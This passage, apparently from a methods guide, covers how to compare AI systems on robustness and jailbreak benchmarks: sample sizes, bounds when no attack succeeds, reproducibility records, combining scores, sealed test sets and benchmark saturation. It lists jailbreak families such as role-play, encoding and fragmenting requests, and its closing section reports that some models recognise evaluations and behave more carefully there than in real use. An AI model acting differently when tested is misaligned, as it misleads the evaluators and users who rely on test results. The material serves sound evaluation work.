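prompts, where *V* is $p_A(1-p_A) + p_B(1-p_B)$ for separate prompts and $(a+b) - d^2$ for shared ones. To distinguish 30% from 35%, they need about 1,370 separate prompts for each system. The number of shared prompts depends on how often the systems disagree:

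| Share of prompts with different outcomes | Shared prompts needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 306 |
| 20% | 620 |
| 30% | 930 |
| 44% | 1,370 |

If the systems' weaknesses were unrelated, their results would disagree on 44% of the prompts. Pairing wouldn't then reduce the number of prompts needed per system, though testers would still have to write only one set. Testers rarely know the disagreement rate beforehand, but they can estimate it from a small pilot.

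The International Network recommends this kind of power analysis, but it also suggests a split that reduces the sample, with 70–80% of a benchmark's items used to tune prompts and settings and 20–30% kept for the final result. For a system with 70% accuracy, reporting on 125 items instead of all 500 doubles the margin of error from ±4 to ±8 points. The Network calls these percentages a rule of thumb and says that the absolute size of each set usually matters more. Testers should therefore first calculate how many items the final comparison needs, then tune on the rest.

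### When no attack succeeds

The formula for separate prompts breaks down when every attack fails, because it gives a rate of 0% with a margin of zero. Testers can instead calculate an upper limit for the true rate *p*, using the same reasoning as FAR.AI's bound on the cost of a jailbreak. After *n* independent failures, the 95% upper limit is

$$p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If all 30 attempts at an attack fail, the 95% upper confidence limit on its success rate is about 10%. The limit falls to about 1% after 300 failures and about 0.1% after 3,000. Two developers could both advertise an attack success rate of 0%, one after 30 attempts and the other after 3,000.

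An upper limit of 1% on the success rate per attempt can still leave a serious risk. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 20 independent attempts at every goal will reach about 18% of the goals. The real limit may also be higher than 1%. Ten rewordings of each of 30 requests count as fewer than 300 independent attempts, because a system that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. A judge that detects only 70% of real successes raises the limit from 1% to about 1.4%.

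### Three ways to check a result

Someone who doubts a published comparison can check it by rescoring the saved outputs, rerunning the same test, or testing the systems on new items. Rescoring can reveal mistakes in the judging or the arithmetic. Rerunning the test also shows how much the result depended on chance or on unrecorded settings. Only new items can show that the original ones happened to favour one system.

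Repeating a test exactly is difficult. Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *Every Eval Ever*, reran three models on 14 benchmarks from HELM, a public evaluation project, and compared the score for each item with the official record. On one set of factual questions, about 92% of the scores matched, and random sampling of the answers could explain the rest. On another benchmark, they couldn't compare the scores because the data software had changed the order of the rows, so the official recipe selected different test items. On a third, the official answers from a model called Pythia were empty and scored zero, while the new run produced real answers with low scores.

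New test items can change models' scores without changing the conclusion of the comparison. For example, models score differently on ImageNet-V2 than on ImageNet but stay in nearly the same order.

Each kind of check needs different records:

| Record | To score outputs again | To run the test again | To use new items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw outputs and tool logs | Essential | For comparison | For comparison |
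| Judge version, instructions and threshold | Essential | Essential | Essential |
| Exact prompts and test items | Essential | Essential | To avoid reusing them |
| Rule for choosing the items | No | No | Essential |
| Model version, provider and test dates | No | Essential | Essential |
| Settings, tools and filters | No | Essential | Essential |
| Attack code and attempt limit | No | Essential | Essential |
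| Random seeds | No | Useful | No |
| Costs and tokens used | No | To match budgets | To match budgets |

A random seed is the number that determines a program's random choices, so reusing it can reproduce an attack program's search exactly. But reusing the seed can't make a hosted model repeat its answers if the variation comes from the provider's computers.

Most of these records take little effort to keep during a test but are impossible to recover later. The International Network advises evaluators to save full logs from both the tested model and the judge, along with the exact version of the code. It also regards preregistration, in which evaluators agree on their experiments before testing, as best practice. In the email example, preregistration would stop the association from choosing the attempt limit that best suits its preferred agent.

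Official guidance is recent and mostly covers ordinary benchmarks. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on a draft, AI 800-2, about choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. The International Network's July 2026 guide builds on that draft but excludes attacks on safeguards. In November 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* invited comments on another draft, about measuring how much AI helps people carry out tasks. Testers of adversarial robustness can use the statistical advice, but they have to add the attack code, attempt limit and threat model to their records themselves.

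### Closed models that change without notice

Anyone can keep a copy of an open model, but a closed model runs on a provider's computers, and the provider can change it at any time. The International Network lists several ways a model can get worse without a change of name. The provider may store the model's numbers less precisely to save money, introduce a bug in the software that runs it, or change its configuration. Two providers may also offer the same model with materially different capabilities. Evaluators can easily miss these differences if they look only at overall scores.

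The guide suggests checking that results on a small exploratory set, for example two to five items, roughly match the developer's published scores. A set that small is enough to notice that a model returns gibberish, but not much else. A system whose accuracy has fallen from 90% to 80% will still get at least four of five questions right 74% of the time, compared with 92% before the fall. Detecting that fall reliably takes about 200 questions before and 200 after, by the sample-size formula for separate prompts.

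Testers can partly guard against vendors changing their models by testing a dated snapshot, which the vendor promises not to alter, instead of a name that always points to the newest model. The filters around the model may still change, and once the vendor withdraws the snapshot, outsiders can only rescore saved outputs. Testers can also repeat the test several times within a few days to learn how much the score normally varies. If it moves by two points from day to day, a two-point change after three months is weak evidence that the system has changed.

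The third remedy is a reference system, an open model that the testers store themselves and run in every session with the same software. The association might get these results, which are invented, for the share of goals that attackers reach:

| | September | December | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 6% | 11% | +5 points |
| Reference agent | 20% | 24% | +4 points |

The reference agent hasn't changed, so its four extra points must come from chance or from the test, perhaps because the judge was updated. Subtracting them from agent A's change leaves one point. This assumes that the change in the test affected both agents equally, and the result combines the chance errors of four measurements, so one point is no evidence that A has become less secure.

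Attack results can also change because a vendor reads the report and blocks the attacks in it. A repeat of the test may then find a success rate of 0%, but the original result could still have been correct, and the agent may still be vulnerable to a reworded version of the same attacks.

### A shared format for results

Every Eval Ever, the project behind the HELM comparison, is a common file format and a public database for evaluation results. Each record describes one run:

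| Part of the record | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Source | Who ran the test, whether they developed the model, and whether the result comes from a run or a publication |
| Model | The model's name and the service or software that ran it |
| Configuration | Settings such as temperature and number of samples |
| Results | Each score, what it measures, whether higher is better, and its uncertainty |
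| Individual items (optional) | Prompts, answers, scores and, for agents, tool calls |

By May 2026, the database held more than 200,000 results for 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks, originally in 31 formats. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* estimates that reproducing the results would cost up to $370,000, even without agents, reasoning models or repeated runs.

The format helps explain conflicting scores. Researchers had reported both 63.7 and 48.8 for LLaMA 65B on MMLU, a test of knowledge across many subjects, because they used different harnesses. The database keeps both scores with their settings. Perplexity scores, which measure how well a model predicts text, can also conflict because some programs average the model's error over tokens and others over words. For Llama-2-7B, Batzner and colleagues got a perplexity of 5.47 per token and 8.79 per word from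 the same total error.

Contributors can leave most fields blank, because a stricter rule would exclude most existing results. The table shows how often some fields are filled in, averaged over the 31 formats.

| Field | Filled in |
|---|---|
| Model name | 100% |
| Name of the metric | 77% |
| Sample size behind the uncertainty | 30% |
| Service that ran the model | 27% |
| Temperature | 23% |

When we count individual results instead of formats, the service is missing or unknown in 98% of them, which means the formats with the most results tend to omit it. A user of the database often can't tell whether two scores for a closed model come from the same provider, or how wide the margin of error should be.

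A shared format can flag missing information but can't recover it. When two records disagree and neither includes the serving details, users may never find the cause. They also have to decide whether two similar records are independent runs or copies of one. Coverage depends on what people contribute, and five companies account for 23 of the 24 most frequently evaluated systems. The format only partly supports tests with images or several agents. None of its main parts is specific to attacks, so a contributor who uploads an attack success rate should add the threat model, the attempt limit and the judge.

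## Reading several robustness results together

A buyer comparing two systems in a results database may find an ID accuracy, several OOD accuracies and a few attack success rates for each. How much information is lost by merging these into one ranking depends partly on how closely the scores agree. If one score predicted all the others, the method of combining them would hardly matter.

### How far one score predicts another

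In OODRobustBench (2024), Li and colleagues tested 706 image classifiers trained to resist attacks, taking 187 from RobustBench and other published work and training the rest themselves. They measured robust accuracy on the original test images and under 23 dataset shifts (15 kinds of corruption and eight collections of new images). They also ran six attacks that weren't used in training. Two allow larger pixel changes or measure their size differently, and the others include recolouring and warping the image. Each model needed 80 evaluations, so they replaced AutoAttack with a method that is about 32 times faster and gives similar results.

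The average drops in the table show that robust accuracy fell sharply. The last two columns extend the trend across models to a hypothetical model with 100% robust accuracy on the original images.

| Training data and attack limit | Drop on new images | Drop under new attacks | Predicted ceiling, new images | Predicted ceiling, new attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, maximum norm | 18 points | 18 points | 66% | 52% |
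| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 norm | 20 points | 42 points | 71% | 35% |
| ImageNet, maximum norm | 27 points | 22 points | 43% | 52% |

The ceilings are speculative because they assume that the trend holds far beyond the data, in which the best CIFAR-10 model under the maximum norm had a robust accuracy of 70.7%.

Li and colleagues also report that stronger models lose more robust accuracy under distribution shift. On CIFAR-10, the best model lost about 30 points, averaged over both kinds of shift, and the weakest in their main table lost 18. They take this as a sign of diminishing returns. But the two models kept almost the same share of their original robust accuracy, 57% and 58%, so the stronger one may have lost more points only because it started higher.

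Despite these drops, robust accuracy on the original images predicted robust accuracy well under most dataset shifts, where a straight line fitted the results with an R² above 0.9. The fit was weaker for noise, fog, contrast, ImageNet-A and a set of artistic renditions. On those shifts, it weakened further when Li and colleagues removed the poorer models, so the line is least reliable among the strong models that people most want to compare.

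Robustness to old attacks predicted robustness to new ones better when the attacks were similar. R² was above 0.7 when the attacks differed only in the size or norm of the pixel changes, but close to zero for warping attacks on CIFAR-10. Ordinary accuracy did not predict robust accuracy on new CIFAR-10 images.

Exceptions can change a model's rank considerably. One model, trained with a method called HAT, fell from 22nd on the original images to 57th overall after the shifts, largely because its robust accuracy dropped by 46 points under Gaussian noise, compared with an average of 9. Another, trained with HE, rose from 70th to 3rd because it did unusually well against new attacks.

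Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues (2022), in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, compared a wider range of measures. They took nine network designs pre-trained on ImageNet, trained over 31,000 copies on particular datasets, and tested them on other datasets with the same classes. This gave 172 pairs of ID and OOD datasets. They then used factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying quantities that could explain many correlated scores, and found four:

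- a general factor behind ID accuracy, accuracy on corrupted images and accuracy under attack;
- a factor that appears only in scores on natural OOD data;
- calibration, meaning how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right;
- differences in performance between groups.

Accuracy under attack added almost no information about OOD accuracy beyond what ID accuracy provided. The best predictor was accuracy on other natural OOD datasets, so a tester who can run only one more test should usually choose another natural dataset if the claim is about new data.

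In this study, accuracy under attack rose with ordinary accuracy, while in OODRobustBench the two were largely unrelated on CIFAR-10. The choice of models probably explains the difference. Wenzel and colleagues used no adversarial training, so differences in how well their networks resisted attacks came mostly from differences in ordinary accuracy. The models in OODRobustBench had been trained to resist attacks, by methods that reduce ordinary accuracy by different amounts. A correlation between two measures found in one group of models may therefore disappear when developers start training for one of the measures.

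Results on synthetic shifts can also be misleading about natural ones. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) used 1,444 models and 29 datasets to test ten methods that predict a model's accuracy on new data without labels. Most worked well on synthetic corruptions but failed on natural shifts. Testers who want to know how a system performs on natural data still have to label some of it.

### When general ability drives the score

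A language model may do well on a robustness test just because it is better at everything. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, describe a way to check for this:

1. Test many models on several benchmarks of general ability, and rescale each benchmark to have mean 0 and variance 1.
2. Find the weighted combination of benchmarks on which the models differ most (the first principal component). Each model's value on it is its capabilities score.
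3. Calculate the rank correlation between the capabilities scores and the safety scores, with higher safety scores meaning safer.

The study used 12 ability benchmarks and 26 chat models, all now old. Its capabilities score accounted for about 71% of the variation on those benchmarks.

| Robustness test | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|
| ANLI: questions written to fool earlier models | 0.82 |
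| AdvGLUE: altered language-understanding questions | 0.66 |
| AdvGLUE++: the same idea with stronger attacks | 0.46 |
| Jailbreaks written by people | −0.31 |
| Jailbreaks refined by another model (TAP) | −0.43 |
| Jailbreaks with an optimised string of characters (GCG) | −0.28 |

The ability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. By that standard, ANLI is another test of general ability. The unaltered versions of the AdvGLUE questions had a correlation of 0.62, so altering them did little to separate robustness from ability.

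The negative correlations for jailbreaks suggest that more capable models were slightly easier to jailbreak, but the evidence is weak. With 26 models, the 95% interval for a correlation of −0.31 runs from about −0.6 to +0.1, and several of the models are closely related. A safer conclusion is that greater capability didn't bring resistance to these jailbreaks. The 2025 contest fits that conclusion, since successful attacks carried over to other models regardless of capability, though it didn't measure this correlation.

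The choice of metric can also make a score depend on general ability. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, is the average squared difference between a model's predicted probabilities and the actual outcomes. It depends on accuracy as well as calibration, and across the chat models its correlation with accuracy was 0.96, compared with 0.20 for a measure that includes only the calibration error. The Brier score is still useful for comparing two calibration methods on one model, where accuracy stays the same.

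Ren and colleagues warn that developers can present ordinary progress as progress on safety, and recommend that every new safety benchmark report its capabilities correlation. A high correlation limits what a developer can claim about the cause of a score, but it doesn't make the score wrong. If a more capable agent sorts odd emails correctly, its users benefit whatever the reason. A test that gave random scores would have a low correlation, so a low correlation doesn't validate a test.

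A tester comparing A with B needs results for a few dozen other models to calculate such a correlation, because two systems are too few. The tester can then check whether A beats B by more than the two systems' difference in ability would predict, as with effective robustness. Without those results, the tester can compare A with a version of B that is about as capable, or test one model with and without the safeguard in question.

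### Several ways to combine four scores

Suppose testers measure the accuracy of two systems in four domains:

| | Domain 1 | Domain 2 | Domain 3 | Domain 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 95 | 90 | 85 | 50 |
| System B | 80 | 79 | 78 | 75 |

The systems' order depends on the rule for combining the scores.

| Rule | A | B | Leader | What the rule assumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 80 | 78 | A | Every domain matters equally, and a gain in one makes up for an equal loss in another |
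| Geometric mean | 77.6 | 78.0 | B | Equal *percentage* changes make up for one another, so low scores cost more |
| Worst domain | 50 | 75 | B | Only the weakest domain matters |
| Average rank | 1.25 | 1.75 | A | The size of a lead doesn't matter |
| At least 70 everywhere | Fails | Passes | B | There is a minimum level, and nothing makes up for missing it |

A weighted mean lets the tester set how much each domain counts. If domain 4 has weight *w* and the other three share the rest equally, A scores 90 − 40*w* and B scores 79 − 4*w*. These are equal when *w* is 11/36, or about 31%. With equal weights *w* is 25%, so A leads, but a fairly small increase in domain 4's weight would put B ahead. When testers can count how often each domain occurs in use, they should base the weights on those counts. Otherwise they should publish the weight at which the order changes, so that readers can judge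 whether the weight for their own use is above or below it.

OODRobustBench contains an example of this. Its overall score is the mean of robust accuracy on new images and under new attacks. The HE model scored 32.4% on new images and 46.2% under new attacks, while the model with the highest robust accuracy on the original images scored 44.4% and 35.8%. The HE model's overall score is slightly lower, at 39.3% against 40.1%, but it would be higher if new attacks counted for more than about 54% of the total. A reader who saw only the overall scores would think the two models nearly identical, even though one is much better on new images and the other is much better under new attacks.

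Ranks can also make small differences look large. In OODRobustBench, 30 places separate two models whose overall scores are 34.8 and 32.6. Ranks also depend on which other systems are included. If three weak systems are added to the example, each scoring between 60 and 70 in every domain, A comes fifth of five in domain 4. Its average rank worsens to 2, and B takes the lead with 1.75, although neither system has changed.

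A profile, meaning the full list of scores, avoids all these assumptions but may not identify a winner. It does so only when A scores at least as high as B in every domain and higher in at least one, because then no choice of positive weights can put B ahead.

### The case for a single metric

In *A comprehensive assessment benchmark for rigorously evaluating deep learning image classifiers*, Spratling (2025) proposes going further than combining domains. He would test every classifier on ordinary test images, corrupted images, images altered by an attack, images of objects from unfamiliar classes, and images of nothing recognisable, using a single metric for all of them. A classifier should reject images of the last two types.

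Spratling's strongest argument is about how researchers test rejection. They usually measure only whether a model accepts familiar classes and rejects unfamiliar ones, so a model could score perfectly while giving every accepted image a random label. Some researchers also report ordinary accuracy, but measure it with rejection switched off. Others set a separate rejection threshold for each collection of unfamiliar images, which nobody could do in use because they wouldn't know which collection an image came from.

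In an invented example, a classifier labels 90% of ordinary images correctly when it has to answer, and it can reject 95% of unfamiliar objects. At the threshold needed to reject that many, it also rejects a fifth of the ordinary images, including many it would have labelled correctly, and its accuracy across all ordinary images falls to 75%. Reporting the 90% and the 95% together hides this drop, because the two figures come from different configurations of the model and a user can't get both at once.

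Spratling also argues that researchers who test each kind of robustness separately can improve one and damage another without noticing. With his benchmark, he found that even models trained by supposedly state-of-the-art methods were vulnerable on some types of data.

Combining these results into one number causes two problems. An average over data types assumes how often each type occurs, but attacks have no natural frequency, since an attacker who finds a weakness will use it as often as possible. An average also counts similar measures several times. If a benchmark gives equal weight to ordinary accuracy, accuracy on corrupted images, accuracy under attack and accuracy on natural OOD data, then for models like those of Wenzel and colleagues, three of the four scores mostly reflect the same general factor. Natural shifts would get only a quarter of the weight, even if they were the reason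 for the test.

The argument about configurations still holds despite these objections. Testers can keep a system's threshold, filters and settings the same in every test, score each response by the same rules, and still report the results for each type of data separately.

### What robustness costs in usefulness

A profile should include performance on ordinary work, because some defences reduce it. Two of the CIFAR-10 models in OODRobustBench make the trade-off visible:

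| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Under the standard attack | Under six new attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 83.4% | 49.4% | 27.9% |
| Training for unfamiliar attacks (PAT+VR) | 72.5% | 29.4% | 47.8% |

The second model is 20 points more robust to new attacks, but it makes about 11 more mistakes per hundred ordinary images and is much weaker against the standard attack. However, the model with the best overall score combines two networks and labels 95.2% of ordinary images correctly, so using more computing power can avoid some of these losses.

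Adversarial training can harm more than accuracy. Spratling cites studies in which it made classifiers less sensitive to changes in which object an image shows and worse at rejecting unfamiliar classes. Results for natural shifts are more encouraging. Wenzel and colleagues found no whole dataset on which higher ID accuracy systematically went with lower OOD accuracy, though OODSelect later found such reversals within parts of datasets.

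With language models and agents, the cost is often a refused legitimate request, such as a tenant asking for her own rent statement. Let π be the share of requests that are attacks, α the share of attacks that succeed and *f* the share of legitimate requests refused. If a successful attack costs $c_a$ and a wrongful refusal costs $c_f$, the expected cost per request is

$$\pi\,\alpha\,c_a + (1-\pi)\,f\,c_f.$$

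Suppose attacks succeed against agent A 2% of the time and against agent B 6% of the time, but A refuses 12% of legitimate requests and B only 3%. If one email in 1,000 is an attack, then over 100,000 emails A prevents four more attacks than B and wrongly refuses about 9,000 more requests. Choosing A makes sense only if one successful attack is worse than about 2,250 wrongful refusals, which may be true if an attack exposes tenants' bank details. If one email in 100 is an attack, the threshold falls to about 220 refusals. Choosing between the agents requires both the attack success rate and the refusal rate, and testers should measure both with the same settings.

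### What each pattern of results allows one to say

The wording of a conclusion should follow from the pattern of scores and their margins of error.

| Pattern | Permitted wording |
|---|---|
| A leads on every measure the claim covers, each time by more than the margin of error | "A is better", with the claim's scope stated |
| A clearly leads on some measures and B on others | "A is better under these conditions, and B under those" |
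| A leads only with certain weights | "A is better if domain 4 makes up less than 31% of use" |
| The interval for the difference includes zero | "Not distinguishable in this test" |
| The whole interval lies within a margin set beforehand | "Equivalent to within 5 points" |
| A's lead is no larger than its greater general ability predicts | "A does better on this test", without calling its safeguards better |
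| Testers measured only one kind of robustness | A statement about that kind alone |

Testers who make many comparisons also need to correct for differences that arise by chance. In ten independent comparisons of equally good systems, the probability of at least one "significant" difference at the 5% level is about 40%. A tester who picks out the one domain where system A wins after seeing the results therefore needs stronger evidence than one who named that domain in advance.

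All three of the common wordings can apply to one pair of systems. Suppose the scores in the four-domain example come from 200 items per domain, with different items for each system:

| | A's lead | 95% margin | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain 1 | +15 | ±6.3 | A is better |
| Domain 2 | +11 | ±7.0 | A is better |
| Domain 3 | +7 | ±7.6 | Not distinguishable |
| Domain 4 | −25 | ±9.2 | B is better |
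| Mean of the four | +2 | ±3.8 | Not distinguishable |

A's mean of 80 against B's 78 would not support a headline saying that A is more robust. The testers could write: "A is more accurate in domains 1 and 2, and B is more accurate in domain 4. We could not distinguish them in domain 3 or on the equally weighted mean."

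## Running a shared benchmark and keeping it valid

The comparisons so far involve two systems tested at about the same time. If fifty housing associations want to keep comparing email agents for years, they need a shared benchmark. Its operator has to keep it useful while vendors release new agents and learn from old results.

### Open tests and sealed tests

An open benchmark lets anyone check a result. Chouldechova and colleagues found harmless requests in a jailbreak test only because they could read the prompts. But developers can train on anything they can download, and published attacks help people who want to misuse a system. Keeping the test private reduces both problems, but outsiders then have to trust the operator.

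| Design | Who can read the items | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public set | Anyone | Outsiders can repeat the test and find faulty items | Developers can train on it |
| Sealed set | The operator | Developers can't download the items | Outsiders can't check them |
| Split set | Anyone can read the examples, but only the operator can read the scored items | Developers know what kind of test to expect | The examples may differ from the scored items |

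Gray Swan keeps the test items in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* private so that they stay out of training data, and collects new attacks through public red-teaming competitions. DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions, is also private. Scale AI, a data and evaluation company, developed it with the US government's AI testing centre at NIST. Scale's head of policy told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests (*Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*).

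Sealed tests become less secure with use, because the provider of a hosted model could keep the questions. Scale has already run DualChem on about 30 models. Operators can ask providers to delete the questions, and can limit how often they use each question.

Outsiders also can't tell whether the operator changed a sealed test after seeing the results. To address this, the operator can publish a cryptographic hash of the test file beforehand. The hash is a short code calculated from the file, and changing the file almost certainly changes the code. When the operator later retires the test and publishes the file, anyone can recalculate the code to check that the file is unchanged, and can read the questions behind the old scores.

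Splitting a benchmark into public and private sets gives developers something to practise on. MLCommons's AILuminate Safety benchmark has 12,000 public practice prompts per language and another 12,000 private ones for the official test. Scale AI's *Fortress* has over 1,010 adversarial prompts, of which 500 are public. It pairs each adversarial prompt with a harmless one to measure unnecessary refusals.

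A split set can also reveal contamination, as in this invented example:

| | Public half | Private half | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent released before the public half | 74% | 70% | 4 points |
| Agent released afterwards | 90% | 76% | 14 points |

The older agent can't have trained on the public half, so the four points suggest that this half is slightly easier. The newer agent's extra ten points suggest that its vendor trained on it. With 500 emails in each half, the margin of error on those ten points is roughly ±7. The operator should rank the agents on the private half.

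Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces a safety index that combines four public evaluations with the company's own private adversarial test. A developer could raise its index by training on the public evaluations without making its system any more resistant to attacks, so readers should look at the five results separately.

### How MLCommons runs its jailbreak benchmark

MLCommons develops its benchmarks in working groups with members from companies, universities and civil society. For version 0.5 of its jailbreak benchmark, the working group used the same language model to evaluate all the tested models. It withheld the tested models' names, following MLCommons' policy for unfinished benchmarks.

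Withholding the names was reasonable, because the evaluator made many mistakes. MLCommons reports a "false safe" rate of 17.1% and a "false unsafe" rate of 29.7%, and says these are too high for high-stakes decisions. It is also unclear how the rates were calculated. If the evaluator flagged 29.7% of safe responses and a larger share of unsafe ones, it would flag at least 29.7% of all responses, but it flagged only 20.1% on average without an attack. MLCommons may have measured the errors on a harder set of responses, or divided them by a different total.

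MLCommons planned to publish v1.0 of its jailbreak benchmark, with named results, in the first quarter of 2026. In February, MLCommons (2026) announced a taxonomy of jailbreaks, labelled 0.7, and stressed that it was "not a Benchmark release". In June, its website still listed the v0.5 draft as the current version.

Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026) published no scores in *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* because they hadn't measured the evaluator's reliability separately for each kind of attack. They thought comparative results would risk misleading readers, since an overall accuracy figure could hide poor reliability on some kinds of attack.

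Their taxonomy groups attacks by how they manipulate a prompt:

| Family | Example |
|---|---|
| Perturbation | Paraphrasing a request or altering its characters |
| Encoding abuse | Hiding a request in unusual characters or a data format |
| Overt carriers | Wrapping a request in role-play |
| Composition and ordering | Splitting a request into fragments within one prompt |

Version 0.5 used looser, descriptive groups. In the new taxonomy, every prompt belongs to exactly one lowest-level category, so different organisations should be able to label it the same way.

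Reporting results by attack family also prevents the common mistake of reading a change in the mix of attacks as a change in the model. Suppose a model responds safely to 90% of role-play attacks and 50% of encoded ones. If role-play makes up 80% of the attacks in one version of a benchmark and 50% in the next, and the rest are encoded, the model's overall score falls from 82% to 70% even though its score for each family stays the same.

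The benchmark's scope is changing too. Version 0.5 included cross-language attacks. The taxonomy excludes them, as well as attacks that take several messages or reach an agent through its tools. If v1.0 follows the taxonomy, its scores won't be directly comparable with those from v0.5.

Maple and colleagues found most of their attacks through a systematic search of research from 2015 to 2025. The working group can also admit a new attack by a faster route if it agrees that the attack has had substantial press coverage, spread rapidly among practitioners or attracted interest from a standards body. Maple and colleagues record these attacks separately. The faster route helps keep the benchmark current, but it favours famous attacks, a bias they criticise in informal collections.

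They avoid publishing exact prompts and recommend controlled access for auditors and participants. This protects the attacks, but most readers can't check how well a prompt represents its category.

### FAR.AI's withheld attacks and Minimal Standard

FAR.AI publishes its methods and results but redacts details of the jailbreaks that worked. Governments, AI safety institutes, leading developers and established security researchers can request the full report. The developers also received it before publication so they could correct mistakes and improve their safeguards. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI says it also held some attacks back.

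Along with the leaderboard, FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which covers the same weapons and cyber domains. To meet version 1.0, a developer must use reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards, so that no known or easily discovered jailbreak of the listed types can reliably get dangerous help from its model. Like the leaderboard, the standard excludes adaptive attacks.

Timm and colleagues argue that failing the standard is more informative than meeting it. Other developers already use defences that stop these attacks, so a model that fails lacks protection its developer could have added. A model that passes may still be vulnerable to attacks outside the standard.

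FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems. A minimum standard works for that purpose because it excludes the weakest products, but it can't rank two products that both pass. Terms such as "reasonable" and "readily discoverable" also leave room for disagreement about whether a product has passed.

Timm and colleagues suggest that developers could improve their safeguards by generating millions of combinations of the techniques listed in the standard. This would make those techniques less useful to attackers, but the leaderboard would then provide less evidence about how models handle unfamiliar attacks. Attacks that no developer has seen could still test this.

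### When a benchmark is exhausted

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so highly that it can barely distinguish them. On ARC-AGI-2, leading models scored about 3% in May 2025. Sixteen months later, in September 2026, the benchmark was nearly solved, with OpenAI reporting a score of 95%.

Suppose two systems score 95% and 97%. Their odds of a right answer are 19 to 1 and about 32 to 1, a ratio of 1.7. On a harder test where the first system scores 50%, the same ratio would give the second about 63%. The sample-size formula for separate items shows what this means for the operator:

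| Test | System A | System B | Items needed for each system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly exhausted | 95% | 97% | About 1,500 |
| Harder | 50% | 63% | About 220 |

Errors in the answer key also matter more as scores approach 100%. If 3% of the answers in the key are wrong, a score above 97% may be a sign that a system has memorised some of them.

Attack tests can be exhausted at the other end of the scale. FAR.AI's leaderboard, for example, can't separate the two models that scored zero.

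In 2026, Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* quoted a warning from Stanford's AI Index that "evaluations intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months." David Slater, a co-founder of the security company Armadin, told Axios that its agents had surpassed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. The agents had used additional training and human expertise, so their scores don't show what a model could do without that preparation. Slater also called public benchmarks "useless", but Armadin sells continuous testing and so has a commercial interest in that claim.

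Before replacing an exhausted test, the operator should find out why scores rose. Systems may have improved at the task, or developers may have trained on the items or found a harness that suits the test. New items written to the same specification help to tell these explanations apart. If scores stay high on them, memorising the old items can't be the main cause.

The operator can then retire items that nearly every system gets right and add harder ones. Retired items can go into the public practice set, where outsiders can check them.

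### Linking scores from two versions

After such a change, an old score of 80% and a new score of 70% no longer mean the same thing. One way to link them is to run some reference systems on both versions. In this invented example, three systems do worse on the second version:

| Reference system | Version 1 | Odds | Version 2 | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 60% | 1.5 | 40% | 0.67 |
| R2 | 75% | 3 | 57% | 1.33 |
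| R3 | 90% | 9 | 80% | 4 |

For each system, the odds of a right answer on version 2 are 4/9 of the odds on version 1. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are a system's scores on the two versions, then

$$\frac{p_2}{1-p_2} = k\,\frac{p_1}{1-p_1},$$

where *k* is 4/9. Suppose an old agent scored 80% on version 1, and its vendor has since withdrawn it. Its odds were 4 to 1, so on version 2 they would be about 1.78 to 1, a score of 64%. A new agent that scores 70% on version 2 is therefore probably better, even though 70% is the lower published figure.

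The estimate assumes that *k* is similar across the reference systems. If it differed widely, a single conversion wouldn't work. The old agent should also resemble the reference systems, because an agent that was unusually good at the retired items would do worse on version 2 than the formula predicts.

Another way is to keep some old items in the new version as anchors, so that the operator can compare old and new agents on the same emails. Anchors have to stay sealed for years, so they are at greater risk of leaking. If a new agent beats the reference systems by much more on the anchors than on the other emails, its vendor may have seen the anchors.

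A new attack can be tested only on a system that can still be run, because saved answers don't show how the system would have responded to it. RobustBench's organisers can run new attacks on most old models because they hold copies of them. Operators that test closed agents can do this only with their stored reference agents, and should mark the scores of withdrawn agents as belonging to an older version of the benchmark.

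MLCommons grades systems against a reference system. A system is "Good" if it gives between 0.5 and 1.5 times as many unsafe responses as the reference, and "Poor" if it gives more than three times as many. The thresholds on the MLCommons results page (7.7%, 23.1% and 46.3%) imply that about 15.4% of the reference's responses were unsafe. If a later version of the benchmark uses harder prompts, the reference will probably do worse too, which keeps the grades roughly stable. But if MLCommons adopts a safer reference, other systems' grades may fall without any change in their behaviour. Running both references on the same version of the benchmark would show how much of the fall came from the switch.

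### Systems that recognise a test

Even a sealed, well-linked benchmark can be misleading if systems behave differently when tested. According to the International AI Safety Report (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, some models can now distinguish evaluations from real use and change their behaviour accordingly.

Let *r* be the share of test cases that an agent recognises as tests. If attacks succeed at a rate $\alpha_{\text{test}}$ in those cases and $\alpha_{\text{use}}$ in the others, the measured rate is

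$$m = r\,\alpha_{\text{test}} + (1-r)\,\alpha_{\text{use}}.$$

Suppose agent A recognises 75% of the test cases and is more careful in them, while agent B behaves the same way throughout:

| | Recognised as a test | Not recognised | Measured rate | Rate in real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 2% | 10% | 4% | 10% |
| Agent B | 6% | 6% | 6% | 6% |

Agent A looks safer in the test but is less safe in use, assuming it never mistakes real work for a test. In Chouldechova and colleagues' terms, the comparison lacks measurement validity.

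This can happen because an agent learned from training examples that resembled safety tests, even if it has no plan to deceive anyone. Old public items are especially easy to recognise, which is another reason to replace them.

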